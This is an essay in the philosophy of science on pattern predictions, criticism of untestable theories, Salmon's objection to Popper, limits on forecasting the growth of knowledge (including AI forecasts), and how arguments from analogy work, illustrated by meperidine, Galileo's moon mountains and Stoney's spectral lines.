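Ten features give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible patterns. A market with both of the features in question can have the other eight in any combination, so the theory excludes $2^8=256$ patterns and allows 768. It does not predict which of the 768 will occur.

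If the theory is false and every pattern is equally likely, a market will fit it by chance with probability 768/1,024, or 0.75. Ten independent markets will all fit it with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 0.056. If the theory is true, they are certain to fit it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.056, or about 18. The last column below shows how this changes the probability of a theory that started at 10%.

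| Independent cases, all obeying the theory | Probability of this by luck | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.056 | 18 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.003 | 315 | 97% |

Weak predictions can therefore add up to strong evidence, but only over many cases. A theory about a system that exists only once, such as the world economy, has just the single case in the first row. One success would barely support the theory, although one clear violation would still refute it. To gain more support from a single case, the theory would have to rule out more. If it forbade five separate pairs among the ten features, a market would obey it by luck only 24% of the time, and one success would be as much evidence as five were before.

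As with coin tosses, the cases also have to be independent. Ten markets whose governments copied the same law from each other may provide little more evidence than one market.

Treating every pattern as equally likely also makes the theory look better supported than it is. Suppose instead that each of the two features appears in only one market in ten, independently of the other. They would then appear together in only one market in a hundred, and it would take about 286 markets, not ten, to support the theory as strongly. The number of patterns a theory excludes therefore matters less than how probable those patterns would be if the theory were false.

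This weakens one of Hayek's examples. Natural selection rules out winged foals, but nobody expected them anyway, so millions of wingless foals give the theory almost no support. Weismann's mice were a better test, because anyone who thought animals pass on their injuries had reason to expect short tails.

### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek usually wrote as if the only obstacle to precise prediction was a lack of data. In his Nobel lecture, he said the real difficulty was finding the particular facts, and that with modern computers it should be easy enough to put them into the formulas. Scheall (2015), in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, argues that Hayek's account implies another obstacle. Scheall calls the lack of data the "data problem" and the incompleteness of the model the "theory problem". Even someone with all the data could not derive what will happen from an incomplete model.

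The ten features can illustrate both. An economist who knows the theory but nothing about a particular market has a data problem. Learning that the government holds the price down there would help, because the theory then implies that the market has no piles of unsold goods. But suppose there is an eleventh feature that nobody has thought to include: some governments that hold prices down also pay producers a large subsidy for every unit they make. Those markets may well have unsold goods, which would seem to refute the theory, and more data on the original ten features would not explain why.

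Hayek came close to recognising this. Scheall cites a 1956 essay in which Hayek wrote that hardly any event in society can be understood through one discipline alone. A complete model of an economic event might need psychology and history, and perhaps some knowledge that belongs to no existing discipline. In the early 1930s Hayek also complained that John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Money* had no theory of capital. Keynes agreed that a perfected theory would include one, but thought the book did not need one for his purposes.

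Scheall grades predictions by how much they rule out, from 0 for a statement that excludes nothing to 1 for a statement that allows only one event. A complete model without data falls in between, and its grade rises as data are added. An incomplete model can produce only part of the pattern, and if too many variables are missing, it produces nothing. Scheall argues that we can't say in general whether a complete model with no data rules out more than an incomplete model with all its data, because the first gives the whole pattern without details and the second gives every detail of only part of it. The answer also depends on which variables are missing, since some are more important than others.

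A missing variable can make the predicted part of a pattern wrong, as it does for the economist in the subsidy case, although Scheall mostly describes it as leaving a gap in the pattern. A lack of data, by contrast, makes a prediction less specific. A missing variable is also harder to allow for, because researchers can list the measurements they lack but not the variables nobody has thought of.

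### Whether anything can count as a pattern

One objection to Hayek is that people can find a pattern in anything. Whatever happens, the defender of a vague theory can find some regularity in the result and claim that the theory predicted it.

The usual reply is that the theory's defenders must state beforehand which outcomes it excludes. The ten features show how much difference this makes. They form 45 pairs, and each pair can occur in four ways (both features, neither, only the first, or only the second), which gives 180 possible rules of the form "this combination never occurs". Suppose the features are as random as coin tosses, so that all 180 rules are false. Each rule still has a 0.056 chance of holding in all ten markets, so on average about ten of them will. Someone who looks at the markets first can almost always find a rule without exceptions and then think of a reason for it.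 The ten successes count in full only if the economist picked the rule before looking, and a rule picked afterwards has to be tested on new cases.

"Beforehand" means before looking at the evidence, which may be older than the theory. Popper noted that historical research can sometimes test a model of a social situation. An economist who has not seen the records of eighteenth-century grain markets could use them to test the rule about price controls.

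A theory's defender has to state in advance both the outcomes it excludes and the conditions under which it applies, and others must be able to check those conditions without looking at the outcome. Hayek held that economic theory describes the patterns that will appear "if certain general conditions are satisfied". Without this requirement, a defender can always reply to a failed prediction that the conditions were not satisfied. Popper similarly admitted that when a rough model fails to match the facts, it is hard to tell whether the model is wrong or merely rough. He thought tests could still sometimes show which of two rough models is better.

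A prediction may pass all these checks and still be too general to use. Hands (2018), in *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science*, defends the textbook model in which new firms enter a competitive market and the price falls. The model doesn't explain well why a particular firm cut its price, since it leaves out most of what happened. But Hands thinks it captures the broad pattern, partly because economists and traders have relied on it for so long. This long use is fairly weak evidence, because people also keep using a poor model when they have nothing better.

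Hands contrasts this with the philosopher Elliott-Graves's criticism of a general framework for biological invasions, the spread of species in places where they are not native. The framework covers all the possible causes of an invasion, and Elliott-Graves grants that it explains invasions in a weak sense. But people who want to prevent an invasion need to know whether a particular plant will take over a particular lake, and the framework's predictions about that are likely to be ambiguous or wrong.

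Invasions are varied as well as complex. An Airbus A380 is complex too, but A380s are so alike that engineers can model all of them precisely at once. Lakes and invading plants differ far more. This variation limits how much evidence weak predictions can add up to, because a hundred invasions are a hundred tests of a rule only if the same rule applies to all of them.

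## Judging irrefutable theories by criticism

Observations can contradict Hayek's pattern predictions, weak as they are, but not Russell's idea that the world began five minutes ago or the claim that God made starlight already on its way to us. Popper thought people could still argue rationally about such theories, and he explained how in a 1958 essay, *On the Status of Science and of Metaphysics*.

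The essay lists five philosophical doctrines that Popper considered both irrefutable and false. One is determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes everything that will ever happen. Another is idealism, which he summed up as "the world is my dream". Popper saw no contradiction in a theory being both, because determinism and its denial are both irrefutable and one of them must be false.

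Popper also considered the claim that there is a Latin formula which cures every disease if a person speaks it with the right ritual. Nobody can try every formula, so no number of failures refutes the claim. Popper still thought it far more reasonable to believe that no such formula exists, because everything we know about diseases counts against it. Norton would call that an inductive argument, like the chemists' case against an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen, and that seems right.

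### Popper's questions

Popper's main proposal was to treat every theory as an attempt to solve a problem. Critics can then ask whether the theory solves the problem, does so better than its rivals, or only moves the problem elsewhere. They can also ask whether it is simple and fruitful, and whether it contradicts theories needed for other problems. *Karl Popper's Conception of Metaphysics and its Problems*, a 2014 article on these tests, includes conflict with previously accepted knowledge among the possible faults.

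Popper applied the method to Immanuel Kant's determinism. Kant held that if we knew everything about a person's mind and circumstances, we could predict what they would do as certainly as we predict an eclipse. Failed predictions cannot refute this, because a determinist can always reply that we didn't know enough about the person.

Kant believed it because he thought it followed from Newton's physics. So a critic can ask whether it really does follow. Popper suspected that it doesn't, and he was sure that a clear proof would have changed Kant's mind. Norton later described a possible counterexample, a frictionless dome of a particular shape with a small object at rest on top. Newton's equations allow the object to stay there for ever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment, with nothing to set it off. (Some philosophers reply that so idealised a case falls outside Newton's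 theory.)

Kant's determinism also clashed with his belief that people are free and so morally responsible. He never found a way to reconcile the two that fully satisfied him.

Since then physicists have replaced Newton's theory with quantum theory, and in many versions of it the result of a measurement is partly random. But in the physicist Hugh Everett's version, every possible result happens, each observed by a different copy of the observer. The physicist David Deutsch, who defends this version, points out in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015) that it is deterministic. So criticism has removed Kant's reason for believing in determinism, but it hasn't shown that determinism is false. A determinist today would need a new argument, probably based on Everett's version, and critics could then examine that argument.

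Asking whether a theory only moves its problem is useful against the creationist account of starlight. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode in a small galaxy about 160,000 light-years away. If the universe is only a few thousand years old and the light was created in transit, the explosion never happened. The creationist then has to explain why the light carries a detailed record of one, instead of how it got here in time.

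Popper gave no rule for what to do when the answers conflict. For example, idealism is about as simple as a theory can be, since it needs only a dreamer. But it doesn't explain why the dream is so orderly, or why it contains people who know things the dreamer doesn't. Most people would decide that these gaps matter more than simplicity.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch proposed a more specific test in a 2009 talk, *A new way to explain explanation*. He argued that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that it is hard to change their details and still explain what they are supposed to explain.

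His example of a bad explanation is the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and forces her into a marriage contract. He lets her go, but she has to return every year, and while she is away her mother Demeter grieves and makes the earth cold and barren. This myth is falsifiable, because if Demeter's grief causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once. A Greek who visited Australia during the Greek winter would have found that it was summer there.

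The Persephone myth could be tested, but its details are easy to change to fit the observations. Deutsch invents a rival in which Persephone escapes and comes back each spring for revenge, cooling the underworld and driving its heat up to the surface, which makes summer. This version fits the same observations with a nearly opposite cause, and nothing about the seasons favours the original myth's contract over an escape. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could have said that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself into the other hemisphere.

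The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Physicists know from other evidence that a surface tilted away from a source of heat warms up less, and that the axis of a spinning ball in space keeps pointing the same way. If the seasons had been the same in both hemispheres, no small change to the theory would have made it fit.

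Even the size of the tilt, about 23.4°, is hard to change. In Prague, at latitude 50° north, this tilt puts the noon sun about 63° above the horizon at midsummer and 17° at midwinter. The heat reaching level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, so at noon the ground gets roughly three times as much in June as in December. A tilt of 40° would explain harsher winters, but the midwinter sun in Prague would then only just reach the horizon at noon, and anyone there can see that it climbs higher.

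In his 2015 paper, Deutsch gives three signs of a bad explanation: it seems not to account for what it should explain, it conflicts with other good explanations, or people could easily adapt it to account for anything. He thinks scientists reject most theories for reasons like these, without running an experiment. He also holds that an experiment can refute a theory only if there is a good rival explanation. When neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light in 2011, physicists had no good new theory that explained the result, and the best explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

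A theory can be hard to vary and still be false. Newton's theory of gravity was very hard to vary, which is partly why Mercury's orbit was such a problem for it. Deutsch accepts this and says a good explanation may sometimes be less true than a bad one.

### Attempts to measure it

"Hard to vary" seems to mean something different from "simple", at least if simplicity means having few assumptions. Some readers suspect it is only a new name for Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more than necessary. In *David Deutsch*, an online thread about the talk, one commenter took it to mean "lacking unnecessary details". Another replied with the theory that everyone acts in their own interest, which is very simple but also very easy to adapt. It can explain keeping money as selfishness and giving it away as a wish to feel generous.

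Deutsch has not given a precise criterion, but others have tried. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, distinguishes two kinds of variation, and the Greek myth allows both. People can change the story without changing its predictions, as with Persephone's escape, or change it to fit new facts, as with Australia.

For the first kind, Elton suggests counting how many different models fit the data equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. The larger the set, the less reason there is to believe any one model in it. But Elton knows of no easy way to compute the set's size for a large neural network.

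For the second kind, he suggests measuring how much someone would have to change a model to make it fit new data, using the length of the shortest computer program that turns the old model into one that fits. No general procedure can find this length, so researchers would have to approximate it. They would also have to choose which new data to try, because no model adapts well to every conceivable world, just as any explanation looks easy to vary if critics count every conceivable change.

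Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a formula. They study explanations of how neural networks work internally, and they score an explanation $E$ by

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ assigns to the data, and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity, such as its length in bits. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, meaning no small edit raises its score.

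Suppose an explanation takes 30 bits to write down and gives the data a probability of 1/1,024. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, or −10 − 30 = −40. Adding an assumption that takes 8 bits and raises the probability to 1/64 would lower the score to −6 − 38 = −44, so the assumption isn't worth adding. If it had raised the probability to 1, the score would have risen to −38, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

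This explains why patching a theory is bad, but not quite what is wrong with the myth. Replacing the marriage contract with an escape of the same length leaves the score unchanged, and a local maximum normally allows ties, so the swap doesn't count against the myth. Forbidding ties would be too strict, because any explanation would then fail if a word were replaced with a synonym.

The formula is also close to Bayes' theorem. If every extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, the score is the logarithm of the theory's probability given the data, plus a constant. Deutsch would probably object to this version of his idea, because he wants to remove probabilities of theories from scientific method.

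Without a good measure, critics can still change one detail at a time and see whether anything else stops working. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do roughly this with sparse autoencoders, a method that describes a network's internal activity as a combination of features from a long list. Changing some of these features would hardly affect what the network does, and researchers can keep lengthening the list without giving a reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suspect that these explanations are too easy to vary.

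### Salmon's objection

Criticism may help people choose the better explanation, but it's less clear that it helps them decide what to do. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) tells a story about a physicist on a plane who sees a boy holding a helium balloon and predicts that it will move forward when the plane accelerates. A stewardess bets him that it won't, and she loses. The prediction satisfied the boy's curiosity and tested a theory about how objects move, but the physicist also used it to decide which way to bet. Salmon argues that Popper cannot explain why it was rational to rely on a theory for that decision.

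One theory about a bridge predicts that its steel will keep its strength for decades. Another predicts that the steel will keep its strength until next January and then lose half of it. Both theories agree with every test so far. There are endless theories like the second one, and between them they predict almost any outcome, so an engineer has to choose one theory to make a specific prediction.

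Popper would choose the better corroborated theory. Salmon asks why an engineer who cares about the future should consider corroboration at all if it is only a record of past tests.

John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, answered that someone who has to choose between two theories should take the better corroborated one, "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon replied that the engineer could also toss a coin, or pick the theory with fewer letters in it. Watkins must have meant that there is no other *rational* basis for choosing, but that assumes corroboration is a rational basis, which is what Salmon was asking him to show.

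Popper himself answered that we shouldn't rely on any theory, but should prefer the best tested one, because he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon thought this missed the point, because if no method gives any reason to expect its predictions to come true, we have no more reason to trust the predictions of science than those in fortune cookies.

Popper tried again, starting from the proposed action. He argued that people should criticise a proposal as severely as they can before adopting it, using the best-tested theories. He anticipated the question of why they should use those theories, and answered that we should adopt critical methods that have themselves survived severe criticism. But Salmon was criticising that very method, so saying that it had survived criticism did not answer him.

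Deutsch would reject the second theory about the steel for a different reason. It doesn't explain why the steel should weaken in January, and March would work just as well. That is a good reason to call it a bad explanation, but Salmon could still ask why we should expect bridges to behave as good explanations imply.

Deutsch explains, without using probabilities, what it means to *expect* a result. A theory leads us to expect a result if any other result would create a problem for the theory. For example, an engineer expects a bridge to stand because its collapse would be a problem for the best theory of steel. We can use this definition to work out what follows from the theory, but not to decide whether to drive across the bridge.

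Salmon seems to be right that acting on a theory because it has survived criticism requires a further assumption, that such theories tend to do better in future. He suspected that Popper had made this assumption without stating it, by believing that the world is regular.

Once we grant the assumption, we can estimate how much surviving criticism should raise a theory's probability. Suppose a theory starts at 50%, and critics would let through 90% of true theories and 30% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a theory that survives rises to 75%. With weaker critics, who let through 80% of false theories, it rises only to about 53%. To judge which figure is closer to the truth, we would need to know how often such critics have been right before. We can find that out in subjects where observation eventually settled the argument, but not for theories nobody has been able to test.

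### Predicting the growth of knowledge

Popper also thought that criticism could show that some kinds of prediction are impossible. He criticized historicism, by which he meant the view that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Marxism was his main example. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper thought the main text of *The Poverty of Historicism* had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In a preface written in 1957, he said he could now refute it.

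Popper argued that we cannot predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.

The first premise is easy to accept, since nobody could have foreseen the Cold War without foreseeing nuclear weapons. For the second, Popper argued that if we could predict what scientists will know in future, we would know it already, so it wouldn't be *future* knowledge. A physicist who predicted in 1900 everything Einstein was going to publish in 1905 would have discovered relativity in 1900.

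Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. It compares Popper to a professor who tells the class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. Nobody can, but that doesn't show that the exam will contain any such questions. The article agrees that people will keep making discoveries nobody foresaw, since they always have. But that argument infers the future from past experience, a kind of inference Popper rejected.

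People can also predict a discovery roughly without being able to predict it in detail. Early in the twentieth century, some people correctly predicted television without knowing how to build a television. Similarly, anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner, but predicting all of the champion's moves requires being as good as the champion.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that we can't predict everything important in history. Popper himself said in the preface that he was not ruling out every prediction about society. Economists, for example, can predict what will happen under certain conditions.

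### The argument against AI forecasts

Some of Deutsch's followers have used Popper's argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence. They say that progress in AI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, so any forecast of it is prophecy, however much mathematics it contains. They also reject the reply that only the dates might be wrong, because that still assumes the ideas will come.

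The argument counts against anyone who claims to know which discoveries researchers will make and when. It's less effective against forecasts of overall progress. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and people who predicted this in 1975 were right, although nobody then knew how to make the chips of 2005. Part of the progress in AI comes from bigger computers, which companies can plan years ahead.

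Deutsch has a separate objection to forecasts of this kind, which, unlike Popper's, allows that a forecast could be good. He says that someone who claims a trend will continue but can't explain what causes it might as well say that a wizard did it. The demand for an explanation is reasonable, and a forecaster can try to meet it by explaining where the money, computing power and new ideas will come from.

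Popper's argument is also a problem for some of the people who use it. In *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) agree with Deutsch that building artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, will first require a breakthrough in philosophy. That is a prediction about what future researchers will need to know. If nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can be sure which ones will be necessary, or that they are a long way off.

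Claims that AI systems will be dangerous, by contrast, are often about what a certain sort of system would do if somebody built it, and they needn't say when that will happen. Popper allowed conditional predictions like this. One of Salmon's examples is the first nuclear reactor, which scientists assembled at the University of Chicago in 1942. Before they started the chain reaction, they had to predict whether they could control it or whether it would spread and destroy the city. They didn't need to foresee any new physics to work this out.

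But the Chicago scientists knew what they were building. They had measured how neutrons behaved in smaller piles of uranium and graphite, and they knew that a few neutrons emerge seconds late, which leaves time to push in the control rods. If the design of a superintelligence depends on discoveries nobody has made, the term "a superintelligence" may be too vague to predict much from. Such a system would also make its own discoveries, so people couldn't predict its plans in detail. They might still predict what it would be trying to achieve, as with the chess champion. Researchers may also discover new ways to control it, and nobody can predict those discoveries either.

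## How an argument from analogy works

The Chicago physicists could predict how the full reactor would behave because they had measured smaller piles of the same materials. Often people can't examine even a small version of the system they want to know about, so they argue from a different system that resembles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives such arguments this form:

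1. The source and the target are alike in certain known respects.
2. The source has a further feature.
3. So the target probably, or at least plausibly, has that feature too, or one like it.

The source is the system people already know about, and the target is the one they want to know about. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, because two things can be alike in many ways and still differ in another.

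### The mice with curled tails

In the early 1930s chemists at the Hoechst works in Germany were looking for a drug that relaxes cramps, as the plant compound atropine does. One of the compounds they made was meperidine, also called pethidine or Demerol. The pharmacologist Otto Schaumann gave it to mice and saw their tails rise in an S-shaped curve. (The encyclopedia dates this to 1934, while *On pethidine*, a history of the drug, dates the compound itself to 1932.)

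Pharmacologists knew that curve from morphine. In 1911, Walther Straub had reported that a small dose of morphine makes white mice hold their tails stiffly over their backs, and that other alkaloids (morphine's chemical family) do not. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might relieve pain as morphine does. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that it did.

*What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thébault, 2016) sets out the argument in its standard form. Morphine and meperidine have similar chemical structures and both curl the tails of mice. Morphine is a narcotic in humans, so meperidine will be one too.

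The tails were much better evidence than the similarity in chemical structure. Meperidine and morphine both contain a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, but atropine contains one too and is not a narcotic.

### The trouble with counting similarities

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in any other. He limited this to things we know a lot about, such as a new species of plant. Thomas Reid had argued in 1785 that there may be life on other planets, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the earth does. Mill would not apply his rule to this argument because he thought we knew too few of the planets' properties for the known ones to be a fair sample.

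It is also unclear how to count similarities, since "orbits the sun" and "gets its light from the sun" could be one similarity or two. The person listing them usually wants the argument to succeed.

Even a perfect count of similarities could mislead, because some similarities weaken the argument. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is very cold, like Antarctica, but it was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Cold makes life harder, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it. The analogy therefore supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars today, even though ancient Mars resembles Antarctica less.

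A matching structure doesn't show whether the features two systems share help or hinder an argument from analogy. This is a problem for theories that measure the strength of an analogy by its structure alone. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, for example, defines analogy in *Analogy* (2025) as a likeness between systems of relations, whether or not the things related are alike. Her definition does describe many analogies well.

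### Hesse on features and causes

The philosopher Mary Hesse studied scientific analogies in the 1960s, using terms she took from Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. For Schaumann's argument they look like this:

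| | Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target), before the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Curls the tails of mice | Curls the tails of mice |
| Negative analogy | Does not relax cramps in the gut | Relaxes cramps in the gut |
| Neutral analogy | Relieves pain in humans | Unknown |
| Neutral analogy | Is addictive | Unknown |

In an argument from analogy, we infer that an item in the neutral analogy will turn out to be positive. Here both items did, since meperidine is addictive too.

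Reading across a row shows whether the two drugs share a feature. Reading down a column means asking how one drug's features are connected, for example whether morphine curls tails and relieves pain by the same process. Hesse called these horizontal and vertical relations. She required the vertical relations to be causal because the argument carries the causal connection over to the target. Both drugs are white powders, but this similarity doesn't support the argument because it has nothing to do with pain.

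Hesse also ruled out analogies in which the target lacks something essential to the source. In the eighteenth century, physicists thought of heat as a fluid because it flows from hot things to cold ones. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that the total amount of heat can change, because heat can turn into mechanical work. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so for Hesse this discovery ruled out the analogy.

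Her causal requirement seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, so Franklin inferred that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve shared features and this attraction. He relied on the fact that lightning and the fluid agreed in every feature he could compare, and he proposed an experiment to test whether they agreed in this one too.

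Hesse further required similarities that people can observe without a theory, and distrusted analogies based only on shared mathematics. Electric current in a wire and water in a pipe obey equations of the same form:

$$\Delta V = IR \qquad\qquad \Delta p = kQ$$

The voltage difference $\Delta V$ equals the current $I$ times a constant $R$, just as the pressure difference $\Delta p$ equals the rate of flow $Q$ times a constant $k$. Physicists have often used analogies of this kind successfully. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence on things inside it, just as a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravity on things inside it. He correctly suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance.

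### Bartha's two requirements

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia article, kept Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but did not require them to be causal. He requires a clearly stated connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one. This connection may be a cause, an explanation, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. He also requires that no known difference prevent the same connection from holding in the target.

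Bartha's own example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have the same total length? The connection in the source is a proof. If the two sides of the rectangle add up to $c$, its area is

$$A = x(c-x)$$

which is largest when $x=c/2$, so that the sides are equal. The proof uses the formula for area, the fixed perimeter, and a rule from calculus for finding a maximum. Boxes have a counterpart to each: a formula for volume, a fixed total length of edges, and a similar rule for functions of two variables. So the conjecture about the cube is worth trying to prove, and it turns out to be true. Rectangles and boxes differ in countless other ways, but the proof uses none of them.

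Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, restates the requirements as a check on the features of the source that the connection depends on. At least one of these features must be known to have a counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one.

Bartha's test is easy to pass. If the connection depends on ten features of the source, an argument passes when one of them has a known counterpart in the target and we don't know whether the other nine do. An argument about a target we hardly understand may therefore pass more easily than one about a target we understand well. Bartha can accept this because he claims only that the conclusion of a passing argument deserves investigation.

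### Norton's fact of analogy

Norton thinks no list of requirements can separate good analogies from bad, because every list will fail in some cases and need further clauses, which will fail in turn. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that every good analogy rests on a particular fact about both systems, and that people should investigate that fact instead of refining general rules.

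Galileo discovered mountains on the moon by analogy with mountains on earth. In 1610, as the line between light and dark moved across the moon, he saw bright points appear in the dark part ahead of it and grow until the line reached them. Mountain tops on earth catch the sun in the same way while the plains below are still dark.

It looks like an inference from the earth to the moon, but Norton points out that the earth is hardly needed. Galileo could have used a person turning their head towards a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up first. What matters is that the bright and dark patches on the moon come from sunlight travelling in straight lines past an uneven surface. Once we accept that, the height of the mountains is a matter of geometry. Some points lit up about a twentieth of the moon's diameter ahead of the line, which is a tenth of its radius $R$. A ray that grazes the surface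 at the line and then hits the peak forms a right-angled triangle with the moon's centre, so the height is

$$h=\sqrt{R^2+(R/10)^2}-R\approx 0.005R$$

Galileo took the radius to be about 1,000 miles and concluded that the peaks were more than four miles high.

The moon also has large dark areas that look like seas, but they contain no water. Both arguments use the earth as the source and the moon as the target, so the overall resemblance between the earth and the moon can't explain why only one conclusion was right. The argument for mountains was supported by a fact about light, but the argument for seas relied only on how the dark areas looked.

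Physicists sometimes test an analogy directly. In 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained how a uranium nucleus splits by comparing it to a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the nucleus together, while the electrical repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. According to this model, the slightest disturbance will split a nucleus if $Z^2/A$ is above about 42, where $Z$ is the number of protons and $A$ the number of protons and neutrons together. The figure for the common form of uranium is $92^2/238$, or about 35.6, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits easily. But the model is badly wrong about the energies a nucleus can have when it is excited. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between drops and nuclei, but they judged the analogy by comparing its predictions with measurements. They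 found it good for explaining fission but poor for predicting excitation energies.

Bartha agrees that nearly every successful analogy eventually turns out to rest on such a fact, but he objects that people often discover the fact only at the end. For example, mathematicians can see that the conjecture about the cube is promising before they have a theorem that covers both rectangles and boxes.

The case of meperidine supports the objection. *The Role of Adrenaline, Noradrenaline, and Cortisol*, a study of how the drug relieves pain, describes it as acting much as morphine does on mu-opioid receptors, which are proteins on nerve cells that help to control pain. *Acute Submaximal Running Potentiates the Straub Tail Response to Meperidine*, a study of mice, treats the curled tail as a sign of activity at the same receptors. This is the kind of fact Norton has in mind, but researchers did not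 identify opioid receptors until the 1970s. Norton allows people to conjecture the fact, so Schaumann could have supposed that both drugs act on the nerves in the same way. But his main reason would have been the curled tails, so he would still have been arguing from a resemblance.

### A short test

Norton explains better why an analogy succeeds, and Bartha is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know whether it will. Together with Hesse's distinction, their accounts suggest four questions:

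1. In the source, what connects the shared features to the inferred one?
2. Do other known systems have the shared features without the inferred one?
3. Of the things the connection depends on, which does the target have, which does it lack, and which are unknown?
4. What fact about both systems would make the conclusion follow, and is there any evidence for it besides the resemblance?

In 1934, the argument that meperidine might relieve pain relied on a correlation. Morphine both curls the tails of mice and relieves pain, though nobody knew how. Straub had found no other alkaloid that curled tails, so there was no known counterexample. The main unknown was whether a sign in mice would mean pain relief in humans, but it helped that morphine worked in both. There was little independent evidence for a common mechanism. The analogy was still strong enough to justify more tests on animals, which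 followed.

An analogy between light and sound was less successful. Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. A violin string likewise produces only certain notes, a fundamental and overtones at two, three, four and more times its frequency. *Tuning the Atoms* recounts that the physicist George Johnstone Stoney compared the vibration of hydrogen to that of a violin string and explained the lines as overtones.

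In 1871 Stoney found what looked like strong support. He took three of hydrogen's four main visible lines to be the 20th, 27th and 32nd in a series whose fundamental has a wavelength of about 13,128 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Dividing the fundamental by those numbers gives 656.4, 486.2 and 410.2, and the measured wavelengths were 656.2, 486.1 and 410.1. But the fourth line, at 434.0, would have to be number 30.2, which is not a whole number. A fundamental 25 times as long makes all four lines fit, as numbers 500, 675, 756 and 800, but with numbers that large almost any set of lines would fit.

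*On a New Law Connecting the Periods of Molecular Vibrations*, an article from the 1890s, says that the search for such harmonic ratios had failed before Johann Balmer found a better approach. Balmer's formula of 1885 gives the wavelengths of all four lines to within about one part in 40,000:

$$\lambda = 364.56\times\frac{m^2}{m^2-4}\ \text{nanometres},\qquad m=3,4,5,6$$

Quantum theory later explained the formula. The frequency of each line depends on the difference between two energy levels of the atom, and nothing in the atom vibrates like a string.

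The connection in the source was strong, because a string with fixed ends can only vibrate in whole-number divisions of its length. But asking the second question would have exposed a weakness even in 1871. Drums and bells also produce separate frequencies, mostly not whole-number multiples of the lowest, so separate spectral lines were weak evidence that atoms vibrated like violin strings in particular. Nobody knew whether atoms had anything like fixed ends or had independent evidence that they vibrated as strings do.

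The argument was still good by Bartha's standard at the time, because nobody knew of a difference that ruled it out. It was also useful to Balmer, who, according to *Tuning the Atoms*, thought of hydrogen's lines as overtones and used the idea to explain his formula.

### Plausible or probable

Some philosophers think even a good analogy establishes little, as Bartha's judgement of the violin string shows. According to Thébault, the consensus is that an argument from analogy shows only that a hypothesis is plausible enough to investigate, and does nothing to confirm it. He allows that analogue experiments, which are new experiments on an accessible stand-in, could help confirm a hypothesis if there are good reasons to think their results carry over.

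One argument for this view is that, under Bayes' theorem, only new evidence changes a probability. When Reid wrote about the planets, astronomers already knew that they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, so pointing out that the earth does the same added no new evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence can be led to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

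Mill took the opposite view, that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. Charles Darwin seems to have thought so too. In 1860 he wrote that the analogy with breeding domestic animals, along with what people knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then tested natural selection by asking how many facts it could explain.

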